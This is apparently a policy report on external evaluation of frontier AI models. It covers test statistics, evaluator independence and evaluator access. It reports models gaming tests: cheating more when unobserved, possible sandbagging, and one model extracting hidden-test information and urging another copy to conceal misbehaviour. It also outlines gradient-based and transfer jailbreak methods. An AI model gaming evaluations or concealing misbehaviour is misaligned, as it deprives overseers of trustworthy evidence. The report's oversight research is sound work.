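Even if testers choose the right version of a model and run it 300 times in situations where it might misuse a password, they could easily see no misuse from a model that does occasionally misuse passwords.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. With a failure rate of 1%, the chance of 300 clean runs is 0.99^300, or about 5%. Statisticians usually rule out only those failure rates that would make the clean result rarer than that, so the highest rate they can't rule out is the one that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. The equation therefore becomes −np ≈ −3, and the 95% upper bound is

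p ≈ 3/n.

Medical researchers use this "rule of three" when nobody in a drug trial has had a certain side effect. *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

With 300 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%. If customers use the model a million times, there could still be about 10,000 failures. The real number may be zero, but the test can't show that. To lower the bound to one failure in a million uses, the testers would need three million clean runs. A single failure among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

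How much this matters depends on how severe the failure is. Ten thousand rude replies in a million might be tolerable, but one reply that enables a biological attack would not be. Ordinary repeated testing therefore works worst for rare and very severe failures, the kind most frontier AI laws aim to prevent.

The bound also depends on strong assumptions. The runs must be independent random samples of the situations in which people will later use the model, and the model must behave in the test as it would there. Repeated runs of the same task are not independent. If testers run 30 tasks ten times each and the model does the same thing every time it sees a given task, they have only 30 observations rather than 300, and the bound is 10%. Attackers are a further problem because they don't pick their requests at random, but keep trying until something works.

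The testers must also notice the failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were before being reassured by a count of zero. If graders catch only half of a model's failures, a model with no recorded failures in 300 runs could still have a true failure rate of up to 2%, rather than 1%.

### Models that recognize tests

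Several studies from 2025 and 2026 cast doubt on the assumption that a model behaves the same in tests as in use. They concern evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested.

In 2025, researchers from Apollo Research and the MATS training program gave nine models 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Their score is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports that the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. Human reviewers scored 0.996 on the agent transcripts. The models also guessed "test" too often.

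Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues ran a similar study in *EvalDetectBench* (2026), with 12 models and 746 newer transcripts, and chose the questions that worked best for each model. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models. These scores are not directly comparable with those from 2025, and the method is still rough. Li and colleagues found that a model's ratings of real conversations depended partly on which company's model had written the replies, and the effect was large enough to change the models' ranking.

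Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

A model that can identify a test when asked may not do so unprompted, or act on it. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), of OpenAI, studied behavior directly in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared how six models behaved in a test of whether agents respect warnings with how the same models behaved in similar situations from anonymized records of real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae. The models' written reasoning identified the situation as a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test runs and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases.

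This is the opposite of what people usually fear. Hsu and Arnesen's explanation is that the models often misunderstood what the test was for. Models succeeded in 61.3% of runs where they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in 22.8% of runs where they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. In a further experiment, telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose had large, opposite effects. The test and the real cases matched only approximately, and six models from one company are a small sample.

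A small experiment from the same month, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), found the more worrying pattern. peralice tested how often Anthropic's models cheat on a programming task, with and without a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Adding the sentence cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only went from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The two studies may also be compatible, because the added sentence told the models both that the task was part of a benchmark and what the benchmark measured.

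If the newer result holds up, the 3/n bound would describe only how the model behaves when it treats its situation as a test. Running the test three million times instead of 300 would measure that behavior very precisely, but it still wouldn't show how the model behaves in real use.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of tests of their behavior. According to Ivanov, Apollo Research gave this awareness as a reason it could not properly assess the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI has also found that a test environment realistic enough for one generation of models may look artificial to the next, according to Infobae. This gives lawmakers another reason not to write a particular test into a statute.

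There is less evidence about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report, which treats sandbagging as a possibility, whether a person tells the model to do it or the model chooses to, for example to get less monitoring. Evaluators often can't rule it out. METR wrote in 2025 that its preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o3 was "not robust to sandbagging by the model", as Uuk points out. White-box access partly helps, because researchers have found signs of evaluation awareness in the internals of some models.

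### Volkswagen's emissions software

A product that could detect when it was being tested has deceived regulators before. Between 2008 and 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected the standard laboratory emissions test and switched the pollution controls fully on only during it. The cars passed the test, but on the road some emitted up to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides.

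The researchers who discovered this were not looking for fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, expected diesel cars in America to be fairly clean and hoped to use them to argue for cleaner ones in Europe. Researchers at West Virginia University measured the cars' exhaust while driving and found emissions far higher than in the laboratory. The US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of breaking the law in September 2015. The next year, the European Union added measurements with portable equipment to its approval process for new cars.

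AI developers can copy some of this remedy, and OpenAI's comparison with real programming work is a kind of road test. But a regulator can drive a car before it goes on sale, whereas no one can observe how customers use an unreleased model. Testers have to simulate that use, and OpenAI has warned, according to Infobae, that even a simulation built from real conversations can contain inconsistencies that a model can detect. Observing the model after release provides some of the missing evidence, but by then people are already using it.

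The cases also differ in who is to blame. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software on purpose, and American law bans such "defeat devices". A model's ability to recognize tests seems to come largely from its general skill, so there may be no engineer to blame and no piece of code for an inspector to find. A law against deceiving evaluators would apply to a developer that trained a model to behave better in tests, but it would do little if the model learned to do so without the developer intending it.

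A developer could still cheat as Volkswagen did, by finding out which requests came from the regulator and treating them differently. The draft European regulation addresses this by letting the Commission require a provider to turn off any logging that could track an evaluation. Uuk supports the provision for that reason.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long written them. A safety case improves on a set of test scores because the developer has to explain why the scores support the conclusion, and an outsider can challenge that explanation.

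A developer might claim that its new model won't give criminals much help breaking into company networks. It could argue that the model lacks the skill, that the safeguards would stop anyone from using the skill, or that its staff would notice misuse and close the account in time. Each argument needs its own evidence. The 300 clean runs might support the one about safeguards, but the developer would also have to defend the claim that the runs resembled real attacks. Li and colleagues argue that a safety case built on a test the model can easily recognize as one must allow for the possibility that it would behave differently in use. They recommend publishing a measure of evaluation awareness next to each safety result.

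Business Standard reports that Anthropic intends to keep several parallel lines of argument because it doesn't want to rely on realistic tests alone. How much this helps depends on whether the arguments could fail for the same reason. Suppose a developer has two arguments, each sufficient on its own and each with a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, both arguments are wrong only 1% of the time. But if both rely on the model not having recognized its tests, a single mistake could defeat both, and the chance of that may be close to 10%.

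The developer writes its own safety case and can make thin evidence sound convincing. A legal duty to produce one would probably achieve little unless a competent outsider also had to look for flaws in it. The developer in the earlier example would have had to explain to such a reviewer why one hour and one attempt per system were evidence of what criminals could do in a week.

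## Who counts as external

An evaluator who hopes for more work from a developer has a reason to be lenient with a weak safety case, so being outside the company does not by itself make an evaluator independent of it. Lawmakers can judge an evaluator's independence by asking five questions.

### Five questions about independence

**Who chooses the evaluator?** A developer that can choose will tend to avoid evaluators with a reputation for severity, and evaluators know this.

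An evaluator may depend on a developer for research grants, computing power or free use of its models, as well as for fees.

**Who controls publication?** An evaluator that needs permission to publish may soften a finding to get it, even if nobody asks for the change.

A developer that can decline to renew an evaluator's yearly contract has nearly as much power over the evaluator as one that can dismiss it outright.

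A member of the evaluator's staff who has just left a developer may still own shares in it or have friends there. Someone who hopes to work there next year has a similar conflict of interest.

An evaluator can be more independent in some ways than in others. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but developers decide whether to give it access. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, CalMatters reported.

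### Three arrangements

A developer can hire its own evaluator, a public authority can assign one, or the state can do the work itself.

| Question | Developer-hired | State-assigned | State-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses? | The developer | A public authority | The authority uses its own staff |
| Who pays? | Usually the developer | The developer, a common fund or the state | Taxpayers |
| Who controls publication? | The developer, unless a law requires publication | The authority, within secrecy rules | The government, within secrecy rules |
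| Who can end the relationship? | The developer | The authority | The government, and the developer too if testing is voluntary |
| Where do staff work before and after? | Wherever they like, unless a contract or law restricts them | Appointment rules may set limits | Government employment rules may set limits |

State-run testing makes the evaluator financially independent of the developer but dependent on politicians. A government that has promised voters an AI boom may not welcome a finding that delays a launch. The American testing center has already stopped publishing its research without a developer having to request it.

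The European Commission's AI Office has engaged a consortium of France's national testing laboratory and two consulting firms, Capgemini and Wavestone, according to ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*. The consortium's work includes technical assessments on demand. The Commission chooses these evaluators, so developers cannot pick lenient ones. But a consulting firm that earned fees by installing a developer's models for other clients would have a stake in that developer's reputation.

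### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether these arrangements matter comes from audits of factory pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had needed to hire and pay a private firm for a yearly audit. The system had safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify any that filed false reports. A team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row.

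Few people trusted the audit results. Factories in the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. For most factories in the study, taking and analyzing the samples cost more than that, so some auditors were presumably not taking them.

The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put 233 of them into a new system and left 240 in the old one. The new system changed three things in the first year:

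- **Assignment:** The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- **Pay:** Each auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- **Checking:** Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.

In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

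Near the end of the second year, the engineers checked a sample of factories in the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particulate matter, a form of air pollution, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit, with 73% between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings.

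Across all the pollutants, the engineers found about 56% of readings within the limit under the old system, but auditors reported about 85%. Under the new system, the engineers found about 62% and auditors reported about 67%. The auditors' exaggeration therefore fell from 29 percentage points to about 5, or by roughly 80%.

Some firms audited factories under both systems in the same year and reported more violations under the new rules, so the improvement did not come only from hiring more honest people.

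About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution themselves. Average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower in the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the difference came from water pollution, and the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty factories in the old system also account for part of the overall difference, which shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1% of readings are capped.

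The dirtiest factories made nearly all the pollution cuts, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a factory exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where a factory exceeded it by less than half. Honest audits reduced pollution mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

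The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution did jump at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had its own effect. The study also lasted only two years, and the engineers who did the checks might eventually have started colluding with auditors. But the regulator found the results convincing enough to adopt random assignment and accuracy checks in January 2015, according to 3ie, an organization that supported the research.

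### What carries over to AI

The finding about firms that worked under both systems applies best to AI evaluation. Qualified, certified auditors reported differently when the terms of their work changed, and AI evaluators presumably respond to incentives too. A legislature that sets high professional standards but lets developers choose and pay their auditors would repeat much of Gujarat's original design.

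The checks are harder to copy. Two competent chemists who sample the same chimney under the same conditions should get similar readings, so a large gap suggests that one of them did poor work. AI evaluation has no equally settled method. Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) observed that no standards existed to promote the quality of evaluations of general-purpose models. They proposed four aims, including reproducibility and external validity (whether a result holds outside the test). In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, Martino Lena (2026) finds that developers still partly decide for themselves what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing.

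Two honest evaluators can get very different results if they give the model different amounts of time. Unless evaluators follow an agreed method, a second test may not show whether the first evaluator was lenient.

A regulator could still check some of the work by having a second team rerun the same tasks with the same tools and time limits, or grade the same transcripts again. It could also plant something for evaluators to find. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Rahman (2012) in which a supervisor secretly changes what an inspector is supposed to observe and sees whether the inspector reports the change. For AI, a regulator could give evaluators a model deliberately trained to misuse passwords and count how many of them noticed. This would show whether evaluators are competent and careful, though they might still go easier on a real client than on an exercise.

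Random assignment also works less well when there are few evaluators. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year and 34 in the second. Suppose only four organizations can test a frontier model for biological risks, and two have recent contracts with the developer. The authority would have two left to choose from, and the developer would have a fair idea of which one it would get. Evaluators also need time to learn how a company's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest that in complex fields it may be better to assign auditors for longer than a year. Evaluators would then spend less of their time learning new systems, but they and the developers would have more time to grow close.

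### Credit-rating agencies before 2008

Credit-rating agencies estimate how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch dominated the business before the 2008 financial crisis. Bond sellers usually paid for the ratings and could switch to another agency. The agencies gave top ratings to many securities built from American home loans and had to downgrade large numbers of them when borrowers stopped paying.

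Two studies cited by Duflo and colleagues suggest that commercial pressure affected the ratings. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared the team that rated complex debt securities at one agency with the agency's internal monitoring team. The monitoring team was less involved in winning business and made more accurate judgments, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared an agency paid by the sellers of debt with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the seller-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

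AI evaluation is closer to the credit rating business than to Gujarat's audit market. It has few evaluators, and their most important judgments concern rare events that may not happen for years. The rating business had three famous firms, and nobody could fully check their forecasts until borrowers had repaid or defaulted. Gujarat had dozens of little-known audit firms, and an engineer could repeat their measurements within days.

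Duflo and colleagues conclude from recent American history that a concentrated market is not enough to secure good audits without a regulator's oversight. They accept that concentration can encourage better audits. A small group of well-known evaluators might be strict to protect their reputations, since a famous firm has more to lose from a scandal.

The remedies after the financial crisis were mostly modest. In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement under which credit rating agencies would be paid upfront. This made it harder for a bond seller to withhold a fee because it disliked the rating, but the seller could still choose another agency next time. Similarly, OpenAI's offer to pay outside assessors regardless of their findings protects their fee but leaves OpenAI free to choose different assessors next time.

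### Independence rules in Europe

The European Union is writing separate rules for the experts whom the Commission appoints and for the evaluators whom developers hire.

Article 3 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) covers the experts the Commission appoints to test models under Article 92 of the AI Act. When it judges an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any shared ownership, governance, management, personnel or resources, whether it has appointed the expert before, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests and stay independent throughout the appointment. A provider may object to an expert, and the Commission may end the appointment if serious doubts arise.

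The Commission can find these experts through an open call, a standing list or ordinary procurement. It can also appoint members of the AI Act's scientific panel directly. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* limits that panel to 60 people and bars them, during their term, from working for an AI provider or having a contract with one that could affect their independence.

Uuk argued in April 2026 that the draft of Article 3 was weaker than the rules of comparable EU agencies. The European Medicines Agency restricts experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the past three years. Its rules also cover advisory work without a contract or a fee, including lectures that drug companies organize. The European Food Safety Authority requires experts to declare five years of interests, including investments and research funding. Both agencies publish the declarations.

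The final text addresses some of this criticism, because it requires a declaration of interests and lets the Commission dismiss an expert who is no longer independent. But its rules are still weaker than the medicines agency's. Suppose an expert left a developer's safety team 14 months ago and now relies on another developer for free computing power. Under the medicines agency's three-year rule, the old job would be a problem. Under Article 3, the Commission need not look back that far, and it would have to decide whether the free computing power counts as shared resources.

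Article 3 also sets no limit on experts later taking jobs with a developer, and it doesn't require the Commission to publish their declarations. The Commission does publish declarations by scientific panel members, so the public may learn more about an expert from the panel than about one from outside it.

The AI Office is preparing a system that would score the qualifications and independence of evaluators whom developers hire. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October 2026, says these evaluators should be free from the provider's "managerial, financial or operational influence". Read strictly, that would exclude anyone who accepts a fee from the developer, so the Office will presumably have to decide how much financial influence to allow. The Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for the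 workshop behind this work says that it does not concern the experts appointed under Article 92.

In November 2026, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the Commission had asked the largest companies how they used external experts, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said the AI Act requires the use of such experts for very capable models. Her reading is stricter than the Act's wording, which leaves room for internal testing. If the Commission enforces it, developers will need to know which outsiders count as external.

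### Auditor standards in Illinois and California

Illinois requires its yearly auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and to be competent, including through experience with technical experts in frontier model safety. The financial interests that the act forbids presumably don't include the audit fee, since otherwise nobody could be paid to do the work.

James and Chase Malackowski, who founded an AI assurance company, point out in The Korea Times that Illinois has no license, registry or disciplinary board for these auditors. They have a commercial interest in seeing such a profession grow, but they are right about this. They also argue that accounting firms know how to check a company against a standard but lack experience with frontier models, while specialist evaluators have that experience but often have research ties to developers. The Malackowskis think the law forbids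 such ties, which seems too strong because a research partnership need not involve any financial interest.

California's SB 813 and AB 1405 create a system for designating auditors, which Illinois lacks. California has not yet settled the criteria for designation, so it is unclear how strict they will be on conflicts of interest.

The panel that advised Governor Newsom in November would go further. According to CalMatters, it recommends licensing auditors and revoking the license of any that lose their independence or expertise. It also wants California to consider having officials assign the auditors instead of letting AI companies choose them.

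Assigning auditors would be a large improvement on the Illinois system, though Duflo and colleagues warn against relying on it alone. An assigned auditor will still skimp on testing if the fee is too low to cover it properly. If nobody checks the work, an auditor can take a higher fee and do no more than before, or a company can bribe the auditor for a favorable report. Assignment would therefore work better in California if the state also regulated the fees and paid someone else to repeat part of the work.

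### Pooled funding

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, proposes that companies and governments pay into a common fund for evaluators. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed the idea. For example, each developer might contribute in proportion to its revenue, and the fund would pay a fixed price for each evaluation. A developer that disliked a report could not punish the evaluator by withholding its fee.

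But if developers could still choose their evaluators, the evaluators they liked would earn more from the fund. Duflo and colleagues make this point about Gujarat, where they thought factories could still have shopped for lenient auditors under a central pool without random assignment.

AI evaluators also depend on developers for access. METR already works without payment and still feels pressure to stay on good terms with developers. A fund would remove this pressure only if the law also guaranteed evaluators future access.

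An evaluator could also take its funding from someone who would lose money if it were too lenient. An insurance investigator founded Underwriters Laboratories in Chicago in 1894 to test electrical equipment, with early support from fire insurers, who had to pay when bad wiring burned down a building. Insurers could similarly fund AI evaluators if they covered enough of the harm that AI might cause. They would have less reason to fund tests for catastrophic risks too large for any policy to cover.

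### Competing licensed verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who served on Newsom's panel, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets". The government would set an outcome, such as a maximum level of risk, and license private companies that show they can achieve it. Every developer would have to buy oversight from one of these companies, which would design their own tests and rules and compete for developers' business. Officials would check whether the companies were achieving the outcome and revoke the licenses of those that weren't.

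Private companies are attractive as evaluators because they can change their methods faster than a legislature can change a law, and can pay scarce experts more than a government agency can. Officials would need to know how to judge the evaluators, but not how to run every test themselves.

Lawmakers have taken up parts of the idea, such as California's independent verification organizations, which developers don't have to use. The FRONTIER Act would write testing requirements into federal law, and Democratic congressman Ted Lieu called for a committee vote on it in September 2026.

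One objection is that verifiers would compete by being lenient. A developer choosing between two licensed verifiers that charge the same price has a reason to pick the one less likely to delay its launch. Supporters reply that a verifier would not risk its license for one client.

Whether this reply works depends on how likely a lenient verifier is to be caught. Suppose a lenient report would win a verifier a $2 million contract, and losing its license would cost it $20 million. Leniency then pays if the chance of losing the license is below 10%. If officials discover one lenient report in five and revoke the license in half of those cases, the chance is exactly 10%, and the verifier gains nothing on average from leniency.

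Gujarat's experience counts against the reply. Its regulator could decertify dishonest auditors all along, but it reviewed their reports mostly as a formality, and false reports were common. They became much rarer only after the researchers changed how auditors got work and were paid, and sent engineers to check the results.

A regulator may also hesitate to revoke a license when there are few verifiers. If one of only four loses its license, the other three must take on its clients, and some developers may have to wait for legally required tests. The Securities and Exchange Commission officially recognized the three largest American credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, and they kept that recognition afterward.

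Revocation is thus a useful threat only if officials can detect bad work and manage without the company that did it. They could detect bad work by repeating a sample of evaluations, but to manage without a company they would need more verifiers than the field has now. Officials could instead assign verifiers to developers, as Newsom's panel suggests. This would remove the reward for leniency, but also most of the competition for clients that was supposed to make a regulatory market efficient.

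### The shortage of evaluators

Nobody has a reliable count of the people who could evaluate a frontier model. The AI Office selected 20 organizations for its July workshop on evaluators, and 19 attended. These figures indicate supply only roughly, because applicants could qualify through AI governance work without having tested a model. Few organizations are likely to cover every subject. The Center for Democracy and Technology lists cybersecurity, privacy, mental health and physical safety among the areas in which evaluators may need experts.

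Strict independence rules make the shortage of evaluators worse, at least at first. Many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned to do it at a developer. If ten experts could test a model for biological risks and six had worked for developers in the past three years, a three-year ban would leave four, who might also have less practical experience.

Uuk proposes a compromise. Until August 2028, people could leave a developer and start evaluating at once, as long as they had no current ties to any provider. After that, a conflict of interest with any provider in the previous 12 months would exclude them. In both periods, evaluators would have to wait 12 months after an appointment before joining a developer. He also wants the Commission to fund training and independent evaluation organizations.

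Better pay would also help. In Gujarat, the new system paid nearly twice what factories said they had been paying, and more auditors volunteered than it could use. But those auditors were already certified, and higher fees cannot quickly produce experienced AI evaluators. Evaluators would also compete with developers for the same recruits, and Uuk's waiting period would keep those recruits from earning a developer's salary for a year after each appointment.

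## What access an evaluator needs

Even a well-paid, independent evaluator can reach the wrong conclusion if the developer provides only the public version of a model and allows only a few days to test it. A law that compels evaluation therefore has to specify what the developer must provide.

### The case against black-box testing alone

An evaluator with black-box access can send inputs to a model and read its outputs but can't examine anything inside it. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) pointed out that most known outside audits of leading models had used this kind of access, and that calls for audits often didn't specify what access auditors should have.

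Their main argument is that testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs and have to guess which ones matter. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000^20, or 10^80, different strings of 20 words. Getting one harmful reply proves that the model can give it, but getting none proves much less, unless the tester makes further assumptions like those behind the 3/n bound.

Some inputs that defeat safeguards look like gibberish, so few people would find them by guessing. Researchers find them with gradients, which show how much each small change to the input would move the output toward a forbidden reply. A program makes the most promising change, recalculates the gradients and repeats. Calculating gradients requires the model's weights.

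Black-box testers can build an attack on a model whose weights are public and try it on the closed one. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from this method. It means black-box testers aren't limited to guessing, but they still don't know which attacks they have missed.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access. Black-box access carries fewer risks than deeper access, works for any kind of model, and gives evidence about the system itself rather than about documents describing it. The paper also argues that the results reflect how the system would behave in practice. That claim is harder to defend now that many models can recognize tests. The paper leaves open when auditors need deeper access, which depends on what they are trying to find out.

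### From queries to weights

Black-box access before release lets an evaluator test how a model responds to particular requests and whether simple tricks get past its safeguards. But if the model refuses to explain how to break into a network, the evaluator can't tell whether it is able to explain it.

Access to a version without safeguards helps evaluators find out how much a product's safety depends on each safeguard. Developers can supply a "helpful-only" model, which has not had the training that makes it refuse. Many also run separate filters that block dangerous requests and replies, and they can let evaluators switch these off. In a hypothetical test of 200 harmful requests, the helpful-only model might answer 180, the normal model 60 with its filters off, and the complete product 2. This product would depend heavily on its filters, since anyone who got past them would receive 60 answers.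 An evaluator with access only to the public version would not discover this, because they would see only the 2 answers.

Even without safeguards, a model can fail or succeed for reasons that evaluators can't see from its score. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators who can read all of it have a better chance of telling whether a model misunderstood the task, cheated or deliberately underperformed.

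How an evaluator scores cheating can greatly change a result. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often cheated, for example by using its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests. METR estimated a time horizon of about 11.3 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. It considered none of these figures robust. OpenAI had given METR the model's raw reasoning and a "railfree" version, but this better access did not settle which figure to use.

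Written reasoning is also good evidence only if the developer hasn't trained the model to keep incriminating thoughts out of it. The evaluator can't check this by reading the reasoning.

Fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further on new examples, shows what the model could do if somebody else modified it. Casper and colleagues cite research in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. This matters most when customers can fine-tune the model themselves or download its weights. Fine-tuning can also help detect sandbagging, because a model whose score jumps after very little training may have had the skill all along.

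Some developers have let outsiders see the probabilities behind a model's replies. A model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it normally picks each one at random according to probabilities it has calculated. Suppose a dangerous reply has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.002. The probability of the whole reply is

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.002 = 0.0001,

or one in 10,000. An evaluator who can see the probabilities learns this almost at once. One who can only collect replies would need about 30,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing the dangerous one. The shortcut works only for replies that the evaluator thinks of in advance, and there are usually many ways to word the same dangerous advice.

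White-box access covers the weights and the activations, which are the numbers a model calculates as it processes a particular input. It lets an evaluator look for knowledge or tendencies that tests haven't revealed. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. With black-box access, an evaluator can only compare answers, but white-box access also lets the evaluator train a simple program to predict from the activations whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the program does no better than chance, the model probably isn't tailoring its answers, because the activations don't seem to contain information about the user's politics. If the program succeeds, the information is there, but the model may not be using it.

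An evaluator can also change the model's activations directly and see whether harmful behavior appears. This can expose behavior that no known prompt triggers, although some of it might never occur in ordinary use.

Casper and colleagues accept that these methods are imperfect. Two years later, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues wrote in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on a closed model. The evidence that white-box access helps evaluators find more problems comes from models with public weights, so its value for the most capable closed models is still partly a prediction.

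### Documents, logs and staff

An evaluator with access to all of a model's weights would still not know how the developer trained it, which tests the developer ran, or what the model has done inside the company. Documents can provide some of this information. If evaluators know which tests the developer has run, they can run different ones. If they know what was in the training data, they can check whether it included their test questions. Access to the developer's fine-tuning code can also save them weeks of work.

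Internal test reports can also show that a published result is misleading. Charnock and colleagues mention developers that report results only with safeguards switched on, which makes a model seem less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them.

Logs record how a model behaves outside tests. OpenAI shared information with METR about internal incidents involving GPT-5.6 Sol, including attempts by the model to tell another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught these incidents. It would worry more if a future model showed much less misbehavior, because training might have taught the model to avoid detection. METR says that an ordinary pre-release evaluation can't determine whether this has happened, because evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

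According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR had some access of this kind for its Frontier Risk Report, which covered the participating companies' most capable internal models and how the companies used them.

Staff can explain what the records leave out, such as why a team dropped a test or who objected to a launch. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors may need staff interviews, governance records and details of how a company divides up its computing power. They propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels are not yet feasible.

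Information about a company can't replace access to its model. A model may have a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on different behavior. Charnock and colleagues say that black-box testers would find one very hard to detect even if they had all the training data and the developer's full description of the model. An evaluator with the weights would have a better chance of finding it.

### Time, computing power and rate limits

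The European Code of Practice treats 20 business days as enough time for most external evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators often get much less. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In three weeks or less, evaluators can try known attacks and run public benchmarks, but they usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. A longer evaluation delays the launch and gives the developer more time to change the model. After 20 days, the evaluators may have tested a version that differs from the one customers get. They may also need access to the version they tested long after the developer has replaced it, because otherwise nobody can repeat their tests.

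Evaluators also need enough computing power. In its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR allowed the model up to 32 million tokens for each attempt at a task. It checked 385 of the longer runs for cheating. If all of these had used their full allowance, they would have needed about 12.3 billion tokens. If the developer had limited METR to a million tokens a minute, they would have taken about eight and a half days. Allowances above five million tokens made only a modest difference, but METR had to test larger allowances to learn that.

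Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have provided METR with tokens for its evaluations, according to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. A developer could therefore limit an evaluation by supplying too few tokens or a slow connection, without formally refusing anything.

### What evaluators receive and what they should

METR published a detailed account of its access to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The evaluation took two weeks in November 2025. METR received an early version of the model on November 4 and another on November 7, and learned on November 11 that the second was final. The next day, it learned that a bug might have affected this version and that it should ideally run its tests again. METR collected nearly all the results in its report after that notice and sent OpenAI a preliminary draft on November 14.

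METR examined 81 transcripts that included the model's reasoning, but these came from only some of its tests. An automated monitor flagged seven as possible sandbagging, and human reviewers judged all seven to be false alarms. The monitor had caught only 79% of artificial examples in an earlier trial, so it could have missed some real cases. METR called its evidence on sandbagging weak and said it hoped to analyze the reasoning across all its main tests in future.

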